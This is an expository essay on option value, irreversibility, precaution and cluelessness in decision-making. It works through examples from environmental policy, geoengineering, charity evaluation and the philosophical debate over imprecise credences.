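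*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) makes the strongest case for delay. In its example, a government can eliminate annual emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant by committing $2 billion that it can never recover. About 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, and the interest rate is 4%. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. That figure will vary unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year, but its expected value stays at $20.

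By an ordinary calculation, stopping the emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option of stopping them later is worth more, $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 per ton. Without uncertainty, the threshold would be $16, and with a volatility of 40%, it would be almost $60.

A more persistent pollutant lowers the threshold, but uncertainty still doubles it. If the pollutant never disappeared, acting now would prevent damage worth $3.75 billion at a cost of $2 billion, but the government should still wait until the damage rose from $20 to about $21, because a short delay adds only a little pollution, whereas adopting the policy commits the government to its entire cost.

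Pindyck got this result by assuming that none of the cost can be recovered, which he acknowledged may be extreme. In his model, damage also changes smoothly, so there is no point beyond which a small delay does great harm. The $32 threshold applies to a government that must eliminate all emissions or none. When he allowed gradual cuts and assumed that damage would grow by 1% a year, a government facing no uncertainty would immediately reduce emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. Greater uncertainty made the best initial cut smaller.

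Pindyck's uncertainty also differs from Epstein's. Epstein held the risk fixed and asked what happens when people expect to learn more about it. In Pindyck's model, higher volatility means there is more to learn, but also that the damage could change more. Epstein showed that these two changes need not push a decision in the same direction, so we can't tell from Pindyck's thresholds what better climate research alone would justify.

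### Recoverable costs and the loss from delay

The town's choice can include both irreversibilities. Suppose that if the harm turns out not to be coming, the town can recover a share s of what it spent on protection, for example by selling the equipment. The expected cost of protecting now falls from 4 to 4 − 2s, so waiting is better only if

r > 0.6 + 0.4s.

If the town can recover half the money, waiting is better only if late protection averts more than 80% of the harm. If it can recover all the money, waiting is never better, however well late protection works.

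Climate policies differ in how much of their cost society can recover. A government can repeal a carbon tax after good news, but nobody can recover the cost of a power plant that closed early because of the tax. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which simulated the economy and the climate together, found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility. A government worried about wasting money can therefore start with measures that it can reverse cheaply, instead of doing nothing.

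People may also disagree about the odds. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, collected twenty published probability distributions for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The distributions differ considerably, although all come from reputable research groups. Suppose two advisers to the town agree that the cost of protection can't be recovered and that late protection would avert 75% of the harm. One thinks the chance of harm is 50% and recommends waiting. The other thinks it is 80% and recommends protecting now, because at those odds waiting is better only if late protection averts more than 90% of the harm.

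A government that expects to learn more therefore has to ask which choice would be harder to undo, and how much protection it would lose by waiting. It has more reason to wait when it can't recover the money it spends and protection will still work well later. It has more reason to act early when the harm would be permanent and it can stop paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

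## Whether the reasoning can justify nearly any caution

In the dam and valley examples, waiting was the better choice only because of the numbers that went into them, and most of those were invented. Anyone who wants to stop a project can invent others. An option is worth keeping if

p × g > h + c,

where p is the chance that somebody will use the option, g is what they will gain if they do, h is the cost of holding it open, and c is the value of any other options that holding it open closes.

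In the original dam example, waiting gave later people a 50% chance of gaining 40 and cost 5. So p × g is 20 and h + c is 5, which made waiting worth 15 more than flooding at once.

Suppose the reservoir would bring in 1,000 in the meantime. An opponent of the dam can reply that the valley has one chance in 10,000 of containing a plant that cures a disease, and that the cure would be worth 20 million. That makes p × g 2,000, so the government should wait. If the reservoir turned out to bring in 3,000, the opponent could raise the value of the cure to 40 million. Nobody can check the probability or the value of the cure, so the opponent can always choose numbers that favor waiting, however much the reservoir would bring in.

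The dam's supporters can do the same. They might claim one chance in 10,000 that the reservoir will save the region from a drought that would cost 50 million, which makes c 5,000. If people can set p and g freely, whichever side names its numbers last can use the argument to justify its position, for or against any project.

People can also easily overstate p in good faith, because those who would benefit from an option may still not use it. If there is a 70% chance that they will want the option, a 70% chance that they will then realize this in time, and a 70% chance that they will then be able to act, p is only about 34%.

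### Every choice closes something

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that all losses are irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people will never have the oil in the years when they would otherwise have had it. A rule against irreversible losses would therefore forbid both drilling, which could permanently damage the land, and not drilling.

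Sunstein's solution is to separate two meanings of irreversibility. The first is option value, which fits climate change best. Regulators who do not know how large or likely a harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. An earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. The second meaning, which fits extinction best, is the loss of something different in kind from whatever might replace it. Sunstein thinks such losses cannot be properly expressed as an amount of something else, but he does not think they are infinitely bad. Only option value justifies paying extra for precautions as such. The second meaning requires regulators to think about the loss in the right way, but it leaves the decision open.

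The paralysis disappears once people compare the sizes of the losses. Jones can work tomorrow, and the Alaskan oil will still be in the ground in five years. If the oil is worth 100 today and its price stays the same, a discount rate of 3% a year reduces that to about 86, so the delay costs about 14. Suppose people might discover in those five years that the land is worth leaving alone, for a gain of 50 in today's terms. Waiting is then better if the chance of that discovery is above about 28%.

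This comparison is harder when the land is the last home of a species, because someone has to decide how much oil a species is worth. But we can still call a small delay to a small oil field a minor loss and an extinction a major one. International agreements also limit the principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, but only where the measures are "cost-effective".

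### The permanent cost of delay

Delay can permanently reduce a benefit as well as postpone it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay means that a vast number of good lives are never lived. If so, keeping options open by moving slowly sacrifices an extraordinary amount of value.

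Yet Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, should put safety before speed, because the chance that this future happens at all matters most to them. Suppose the future could last a billion equally good years. A ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of its value, so the delay is worth accepting if it raises the chance of that future by about one in a hundred million.

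This gives the cost of delay so little weight that the original objection returns. Supporters of almost any safety measure could claim that it reduces the risk by one in a hundred million, and that claim would be enough to justify it.

But delay can itself be dangerous. Suppose that each year a war or pandemic has a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining the future, and that the new technology would end this risk. A ten-year delay then adds about a 1% chance of ruin, an expected loss a million times larger than that from the lost time alone. The delay is worth accepting only if it makes the technology itself less likely to ruin the future by at least roughly one percentage point. Nobody can estimate that reduction exactly, but people can argue about it with evidence, starting with what researchers would do with the ten years.

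The calculation changes again for anyone who cares mainly about people who are already alive. A patient with five years to live will die before a cure arrives if it comes ten years late. So the harm from waiting has to include what happens to people who go without while others delay the decision.

### A preference for whatever already exists

Keeping options open usually means leaving things as they are for now, so people can argue for it simply because they are attached to the present. Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to detect this in *The Reversal Test*. They imagine a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Someone who opposes raising intelligence and also opposes lowering it is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best of a wide range of possible levels, and needs to give a reason for thinking so. The *Reversal test* entry on the discussion site LessWrong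 applies the test to people who object to longer human lives. They should either accept that shorter lives would be better or have strong reasons to think that the current length is ideal.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet this challenge. One possible answer is irreversibility, since a change that nobody can undo may be worth avoiding even if the present level is not ideal. But this counts only against changes that are hard to undo. Suppose a nature reserve covers 30% of a region, and an official opposes both shrinking it to 25% and enlarging it to 35%, each time in the name of keeping options open. Shrinking it would destroy old forest that would take centuries to grow back. Enlarging it would stop people from building on some farmland, but a later government could lift the restriction. Option value is therefore a reason not to shrink the reserve, but it may well be a reason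 to enlarge it.

Another check is to reverse the starting point, so that the valley in the dam example is already flooded and someone proposes to demolish the dam. Nobody could ever rebuild the dam, but the valley would recover fully. With the original numbers, demolishing the dam now is worth 50 on average, while keeping it and letting later people decide is worth at least 80. Someone who would wait before flooding the valley to keep options open should therefore also wait before draining it. If they would drain it at once, their reason for waiting in the original case was a preference for wild valleys.

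### Opposite policies from the same premise

In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen reopened a debate about deliberately cooling the planet, for example by putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. He thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but saw little reason to expect governments to do it.

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, calls one case for geoengineering research the "arm the future" argument. According to this argument, if governments fail to cut emissions, people fifty years or more from now may have to choose between catastrophic warming and artificial cooling. Both are bad, but cooling is less bad. Scientists should start serious research soon because otherwise cooling won't be available.

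Opponents also appeal to keeping options open. *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering*, Betz and Cacean's map of the arguments on both sides, includes the claim that society can reverse the changes in behaviour that emissions policies cause more easily than a technical intervention. This is a reason to put emissions cuts first. *The Detailed Structure of the Sub-debates*, a chapter from the same project, adds that research on cooling could use up money and attention that emissions cuts need, or become impossible to stop.

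Gardiner uses a parody to show how much this form of argument can justify. In his example, climate chaos might one day force a family to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting is less bad, but the family can do it only if they have prepared, so the parents should take their children out of school now and train them in combat. Gardiner considers this an overreaction, and also an evasion of responsibility because people should be working to prevent the chaos. The plan also fails the formula, since the children would lose their education to prepare for something unlikely. Research on cooling requires society to give up much less, so the parody does not refute the argument for that research.

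Gardiner's other objections do more damage, because they concern costs and alternatives that the argument leaves out:

- Research could weaken the will to cut emissions, and so make the emergency more likely.
- Other preparations might help later people more, such as a stockpile of solar panels or an international programme for climate refugees.
- A generation that causes an emergency owes its victims more than a risky way out, and may have to compensate them too.

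Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, spells out the argument's assumptions in order to determine which objections undermine it. This is a good way to handle a premise that both sides share, because it turns a dispute about the value of options into one about particular quantities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that later people will need to cool the planet, that having the technology ready would then be worth 100, and that the research costs 1. If timely emissions cuts are worth 200, research is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of those cuts by more than 4.5 percentage points. (This ignores the fact that cooling is more likely to be needed if the cuts don't happen.)

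So the two sides can agree that options are valuable and still disagree about whether the true figure is above or below 4.5. The chapter on the sub-debates cites the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, as saying that it is uncertain how large any trade-off is. Keith and colleagues argue that research and emissions cuts may well coexist.

Each side should also be consistent in what it assumes about future governments. An opponent of research who expects governments to misuse a cooling technology cannot also assume that they will responsibly make deep emissions cuts. A supporter who thinks governments are too selfish to cut emissions has to explain why they would use the technology well.

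### Paying to keep poor options open

People may also find these arguments more persuasive than they should, because they dislike seeing an option disappear. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this dislike with a computer game. Participants saw three doors, each leading to a room where every click paid a small, varying sum. They had 100 clicks, and changing rooms used one without paying anything. For some participants, all three doors stayed available. For others, any door they were not using shrank with each click and vanished for good after 15, unless they clicked on it in time.

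The first experiment had 157 participants, and every room paid an average of 3 cents per click, so the most profitable plan was to choose a room and stay there. People with permanent doors changed rooms 7.5 times on average, and people with vanishing doors 16.7 times. By switching, the first group lost 8% of what they could have earned and the second group lost 14%.

This may have been reasonable, because the participants did not know what the rooms paid and had to explore. In the second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, Shin and Ariely therefore told some participants that the three rooms paid the same on average, and gave others a full practice round. Neither significantly changed the effect of vanishing doors. Under the formula, the people who knew the averages had almost nothing to gain from a second door, but they still used clicks to keep it. In the third experiment, the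 effect persisted despite an explicit charge of 3 cents per switch.

The fourth experiment, with 91 people, tested whether participants wanted flexibility or hated losing a door. The rooms now paid averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Some participants could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so letting it vanish closed off nothing. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, significantly more than the 6.1 times for people with permanent doors. People whose doors vanished for good changed rooms 12.8 times, not significantly different from 10.4. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was the stronger motive. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate desire for flexibility.

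People are better at giving up options that are clearly worse. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When the doors could vanish and all paid the same on average, participants tended to keep four to six open until the end. When some doors paid five times as much as others, they kept only one to three open.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) argue in *Foraging for Alternatives* that the habit of keeping options open can be rational. They had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. In the casino where payments supposedly stayed steady, the threat of losing access to a room raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was larger where the machines supposedly paid less with use, which makes sense because a player there would need alternatives. But the threat also increased switching where the machines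 supposedly paid more with use, even though players there had little reason to keep other rooms open.

By the same reasoning, a society that depends on one pesticide should pay for alternatives, because pests become resistant to it. A society has less reason to maintain several incompatible railway gauges, because a rail network becomes more useful as it grows.

The door experiments show that people feel strongly about keeping options even when those options are nearly worthless or free to recover, so the feeling is poor evidence of an option's value. Surveys that ask what people would pay to keep a park open may partly measure the same feeling. However, the participants could watch the doors shrink, while many real options disappear unnoticed, as when a plant dies out before a botanist has described it. People may well pay too little to keep options of that kind.

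### Limits on worst-case reasoning

Some philosophers who defend precaution have also tried to limit it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner asks when it is reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following Rawls, Gardiner sets three conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires that the outcomes be realistic possibilities.

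Suppose a town can choose between a water supply certain to be worth 45 and one that will be worth 60 unless it poisons the groundwater. Chemists know how the poisoning could happen but cannot estimate its probability. If 45 already meets the town's needs, the conditions hold and the town should take the safe supply. In a poor town, the extra 15 might pay for a clinic, in which case the second condition would fail and the town would have to weigh the risk as best it could.

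The example of the imaginary cure in the valley does not clearly meet any of the conditions. The opponent has stated a probability, though it is invented. The income of 1,000 matters to the people who would receive it, and missing out on a possible cure leaves people no worse off than they are now. There is no evidence that the plant exists.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), requires precautions to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle used to justify it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions. If a one-in-10,000 chance with no evidence is enough reason to stop the dam, the same chance of the imaginary drought is enough reason not to block it. The dam's opponent therefore has to require stronger evidence, such as the discovery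 of related plants with medical uses. Even then, collecting the valley's plants and growing them elsewhere might be cheaper than blocking the dam.

### A test for appeals to option value

These limits suggest five things that anyone who appeals to option value should do.

1. Say who would use the option, and what they would learn in the meantime that could lead them to use it.
2. Give evidence for p and g, and apply the same standard of evidence to what would be lost by keeping the option open.
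3. Compare p × g with h + c, and find how large p has to be for the option to be worth keeping.
4. Look for a cheaper way to keep the same option.
5. Name a date or a finding that would end the wait.

Suppose a country's farmers are about to replace their old varieties of wheat with a new one, and a seed bank proposes to freeze samples of the old varieties. Plant breeders would use them if a disease attacked the new variety. Records from similar collections suggest a 5% chance that breeders will need a trait they cannot find elsewhere, which would be worth $200 million in today's terms. Storage for fifty years costs $2 million, and the seed bank would have to give up another project with a net benefit of $1 million. So p × g is $10 million and h + c is $3 million, and the proposal would pass at any chance above 1.5%. Paying farmers to keep growing the old varieties would preserve much the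 same option, but it would cost $40 million and so would fail. The seed bank can review the collection every ten years and throw out duplicates.

Now suppose a new vaccine has passed the usual trials and would save 10,000 lives a year, and a group proposes to ban it for twenty years in case it causes a fatal illness decades later. The group estimates a 1% chance that the illness would kill one million people. Even if the ban were certain to prevent all those deaths, p × g would be 10,000 lives, while 200,000 people would die without the vaccine. The chance would have to be above 20% for the ban to save more lives than it lost in expectation.

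The proposal also fails the first requirement. If nobody outside the trials receives the vaccine, only the trial volunteers can reveal its late effects, and doctors can follow them without a ban. The disease, like the vaccine, could have long-term effects that nobody has imagined, so the group can't justify the ban just by pointing to unimagined side effects. Health officials could keep more of the option and give up far less by using the vaccine now, registering everyone who receives it, and stopping if an unusual illness appears.

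## Cluelessness about long-run consequences

A government planning a dam can list its possible effects on the valley, but not all its other effects, which may matter far more over centuries. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that the same is true of nearly every act. Even small acts change who is born, so people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences.

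Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. A few drivers have to wait, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Before long, a couple conceives slightly later than they otherwise would have, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and they have a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the decision to stop.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger of Passau, who reportedly said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, an obviously good deed had terrible consequences that nobody could have foreseen at the time.

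Lenman used this ignorance to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) lay out the argument using Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust as an example. That decision changed who has been born ever since. If its rightness depends on all its consequences for all time, nobody can tell whether it was wrong. But everyone can tell that it was, so consequentialism must be false.

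Burch-Brown (2014) replies in *Clues for consequentialists* that Lenman is too pessimistic, because there are good statistical reasons to expect some patterns of action to turn out better than others. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a later essay with the same title as Lenman's, adds that whether consequences matter is a separate question from whether people can reliably track them. But the problem isn't only for consequentialists, because almost everyone thinks consequences matter to some extent, and people can't take consequences into account if they have no idea what they will be.

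### Why remote effects neither fade nor cancel out

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves begins with objective betterness. One act is objectively better than another if the whole future that follows it is better, whether or not anyone could have known this. People usually compare acts by their foreseeable effects, but that comparison is right only if the unforeseeable effects would not reverse it.

The example of the old woman shows why it is implausible to suggest, as the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart did, that effects usually fade with time, like ripples on a pond. The number of people who owe their existence to the delay grows from one generation to the next, and the difference between what one child does in a lifetime and what another would have done usually matters much more than one safe crossing.

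Greaves argues that the good and bad remote effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly. She uses the theory of random walks, which describes the total of many independent steps that are each as likely to go up as down. Suppose helping the woman does 1 unit of good and has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Many of these effects will cancel out, but their total will on average be about 80 away from zero, which is 0.8 times the square root of the number of effects. The chance that they cancel out exactly is about 0.8%. Helping is therefore objectively better with a probability of only about 50.4%.

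Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another.

### Indifference and its paradoxes

People can still compare acts by their expected value. Helping the old woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her is just as likely to. Each remote effect in the example therefore has an expected value of zero, so all 10,000 together add nothing, and the expected value of helping is still 1. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

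The argument relies on the principle of indifference, according to which people should give two possibilities the same credence if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can contradict itself when the possibilities are divided in different ways, which is known as the problem of multiple partitions. Greaves gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are that the cover is red or not red, the principle seems to require a credence of 1/2 that it is red. If they are that the cover is red, green, blue, yellow or something else, the principle seems to require 1/5.

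Sometimes several ways of dividing up the possibilities look equally natural but give different probabilities. Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour. The chance that it averaged more than 40 miles an hour is 1/2 if all the times are equally likely, but 2/3 if all the speeds are equally likely.

Greaves replies that these paradoxes refute only an unrestricted principle. Someone who rejected every form of it could not say that an unfamiliar coin has an even chance of landing heads. They would also have no grounds for following their doctor's advice, because the statistical reasoning behind medical trials usually starts from an assumption of this kind. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction, but thinks people can recognise some cases where indifference is clearly appropriate, including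 the old woman's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a more serious problem.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss, because there are specific reasons to think that each act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's, and it is unclear how to weigh those reasons. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Her slides on the same argument assume that $3,000 saves one young child's life, or about $50 per year of healthy life. But saving the child also affects the size of the population. The population could grow, because the child will probably have children, or shrink, because parents who expect their children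 to survive tend to have fewer. Either change could be good or bad. Foreign-funded nets might even weaken local pressure on governments to provide health care. Greaves thinks these effects almost certainly add up to more than the 60 years of life that the donation buys, but nobody knows whether the total is good or bad.

The principle of indifference does not help here because the reasons on each side are not symmetrical. For example, a larger population could strain the natural world, but there is also evidence that larger populations produce more inventions. No sensible rule requires a credence of exactly 0.5 whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

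Researchers can answer parts of the question. Mogensen cites several studies in which births fall enough to offset the effect of saving children's lives on population size, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death averted. But even if demographers settled this, people would still disagree about whether a larger population is good for the world.

As with choosing a charity, there are reasons on both sides when people decide whether to go to war, have children or accept a job, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Greaves regards this as a puzzle. Either donors worry too much, or having reasons on both sides does not fully explain why choosing a charity is so uncomfortable.

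### Imprecise credences and maximality

Greaves explores the idea that donors in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, but allows that settling on a single credence and calculating may be the right response in the end. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) illustrates the appeal of imprecise credences before arguing against them. In its example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, and it seems more honest to give a range such as 10% to 80%.

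Someone who uses a range of probability assignments needs a new decision rule, because an act can have a high expected value under one assignment and a low one under another. One such rule, maximality, permits an option unless another has a higher expected value under every assignment in the range. Greaves doubts that this captures how uncomfortable cluelessness feels, since it makes the choice look like one between two identical meals, where nobody minds picking at random.

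Mogensen uses maximality to compare the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, while the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell. If only these effects count, the malaria charity looks like the easy choice.

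But both donations could also slightly change the risk of human extinction, for example by affecting the environment or the pace of invention. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, a donation that saves one life does more harm than good if it raises the risk by more than one in ten million billion. No evidence could rule out an effect that small. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable set of assignments will include at least one under which Make-A-Wish is better. If so, maximality permits donating to either charity.

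This doesn't mean the two are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the malaria charity's advantage ranges from −1,000 to +1,000 lives, depending on the assignment. If it finds a way to save one more life, the range becomes −999 to +1,001, and the charities are still unranked.

Mogensen expects the same to be true of many other comparisons between charities. Projects to reduce extinction risk may also face this problem, since nobody can observe whether they improve the distant future.

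Adding more charities can change which options are permissible. Suppose nets are worth 5 under one assignment and −5 under the other, while a wish is worth 1 under both. Neither option is better under both. A third charity worth 2 under both would rule out the wish but not the nets. Mogensen also considers a stricter rule that permits an act only if it is best under at least one assignment. If nets are harmful because they increase the population, supporting family planning might be better than granting a wish. The stricter rule could therefore forbid the wish even if no single alternative beats it under every assignment.

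Mogensen does not claim to have proved that a reasonable person's credences must be so spread out, or that maximality is correct, and is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right. The difficulty is finding a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating how uncertain the distant future is.

A further objection is that maximality depends too much on exactly where the set ends. An act is optional if its expected value ranges from −0.1 to 50, but required if it ranges from 0.1 to 50. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that such a jump is implausible when the boundary is arbitrary, and suggests comparing midpoints instead. In this example the midpoint moves only from 24.95 to 25.05.

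### The case for precise credences

Elga uses two bets on whether it will rain to argue that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone is offered A and then immediately B, knowing from the start that both bets will be offered.

If their credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits them to refuse each bet when it is offered. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is foolish. Someone with a precise credence would never refuse both, because A is worth taking if their credence in rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%.

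Elga considers several ways to repair the rule. One is to use the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, but someone who thinks an exact credence is unjustified should be just as suspicious of an exact price. Another is to allow someone to refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects that Bet B offers the same money whether or not someone has already refused Bet A, so a person who cares only about money should treat it the same way in both cases.

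In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that people with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013), Sud finds an acceptable rule that avoids Elga's result, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. The dispute continues, and Grilo (2026) endorses Elga's conclusion in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

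Another argument for precise credences is that people who make exact forecasts of political events often do better than chance. *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that this record does not settle how precise credences should be, especially on unfamiliar questions. Forecasters learn within a year or two whether they were right about an election, but nobody has checked a forecast of a bednet's effects over 10,000 years.

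Even if Elga is right, precise credences do not make the choice between charities much easier. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different credences. Suppose they agree that a donation's remote effects will either save 1,000 lives or lead to 1,000 deaths. One has a credence of 0.51 that the effects are good, which gives an expected value of +20 lives. The other has a credence of 0.49, which gives −20. Each has a definite answer, but neither has an argument that should persuade the other. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) also gives a formal account of cluelessness that does not use imprecise credences, so cluelessness may remain a problem even if credences are precise.

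### Effects that researchers can study

In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) tries to reduce the problem by looking at how acts cause their remote effects. A cause is insensitive if it would have the same effect in many different circumstances, and sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break the connection. Smoking is an insensitive cause of cancer because it causes cancer in people with very different lives. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a particular child, but it would be a sensitive cause, because the birth would also depend on thousands of other people happening to be in certain places at certain times.

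Sensitive causes usually produce simple cluelessness, and Friederich argues that people can ignore them. Complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive causes, whose effects are regular enough to give people reasons to expect them, and researchers can often study these effects. Insensitive causes can also produce simple cluelessness, as when a traveller at an unmarked fork in the road has no idea which way leads to the harbour, although the choice reliably determines whether they catch the boat.

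Friederich applies this to the malaria charity. Donors can ignore the possibility that a child it saves will become a brutal military leader, because the cause is sensitive. Researchers can look for local side effects, and GiveWell examined whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, treat communities unequally or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Decades of evidence count against the worry that saving lives in poor countries will cause overpopulation and ecological collapse, since life expectancy has risen and extreme poverty has fallen without the catastrophes that some writers predicted in the 1960s.

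This is a good answer to fears about the next few decades, but it is weaker against Greaves's original worry, which covers all of the future. An effect can be regular and still take too long for anyone to study, and we can learn little from fifty good years about how a larger population will affect the next thousand years.

Greaves later suggested choosing acts, such as reducing the risk of extinction, mainly for their expected effects on the very long term. Friederich doubts that this avoids complex cluelessness. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make war more likely if it makes a first strike more attractive. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous to prepare for a pandemic could start one by accident. Researchers can examine a bednet charity's record, but there is no comparable record of preventing extinction.

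### Choosing what is good enough

People who plan for the long term often look for a choice that will do acceptably well in many different futures, instead of the one with the highest expected value. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe this approach, called robust satisficing, as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

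In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) assess the rule as researchers at the RAND Corporation use it in policy analysis. One of their concerns is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Suppose a town considers four future climates: wet, mild, dry and very dry. One water plan is acceptable in all but the wet climate, and another is acceptable only in the wet and mild ones. The first looks more robust because it is acceptable in three futures rather than two. But if the analysts divide the wet climate into three types, the second plan is acceptable in four futures out of six and the first in only three. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, so it runs into the problem of multiple partitions again.

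Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best option while taking robustness into account. A town has a practical reason to settle if it knows how much water it needs and gains little from having more. The choice between the two charities has no such threshold. If each charity could slightly increase the risk of extinction, and such an increase would be unacceptable, then neither is acceptable in every future.

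### Whether cluelessness favours keeping options open

Cluelessness about the long-run effects of their acts does not alone show that people should avoid doing anything irreversible, and Greaves does not conclude that they should. Doing nothing and waiting also have remote effects, and people may be just as clueless about those.

Some ethical views seem to favour doing nothing. Friederich describes an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that anyone with a duty not to cause serious harm faces paralysis. Suppose helping the old woman does 1 unit of immediate good, and its remote effects are equally likely to be worth +80 or −80. If causing harm counts twice as much as doing good, the remote effects are worth −40 on average, so the helper should stay at home. Going out to gather information would be wrong for the same reason. The argument is more convincing as an objection to such views than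 as advice to do nothing.

The argument for waiting becomes stronger when waiting would reveal whether an act would succeed. Suppose an irreversible act gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, and the decision-maker's credence in success ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If p is the probability of success, acting now has an expected value of 20p − 10. Waiting reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals whether the act would succeed, so the decision-maker can then act only if it would. The expected value of waiting is therefore 10p − 1.

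| Choice | If p is 0.3 | If p is 0.5 | If p is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Maximality doesn't rank acting now against doing nothing, but it requires waiting, because waiting is better than both throughout the range. Anyone with a precise credence in that range should also wait. In fact, waiting is the best choice for any p between 0.1 and 0.9. The decision-maker doesn't have to settle the dispute between Elga and Mogensen, or even know whether success is more likely than failure.

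With credences from 0.3 to 0.7, waiting beats both alternatives throughout the range only if the loss from waiting is less than 3. If the answer might not arrive, waiting remains better throughout the range only if the chance that it arrives is above 5/7, or about 71%. This is true whether the decision-maker would act or do nothing without an answer.

A trial can show within a few years whether a new crop fails in a drought, but no trial will show whether a larger population is good for people in the year 5000. Someone who postpones a donation until that question has an answer will never donate. Partial evidence may also be less useful to someone with imprecise credences than to someone with precise ones. Quasi-option value is never negative in Hanemann's formula, but Mogensen notes that, with imprecise credences, a rule that judges each act by its lowest expected value can require people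 to pay to avoid free information, and that maximality can permit them to avoid it.

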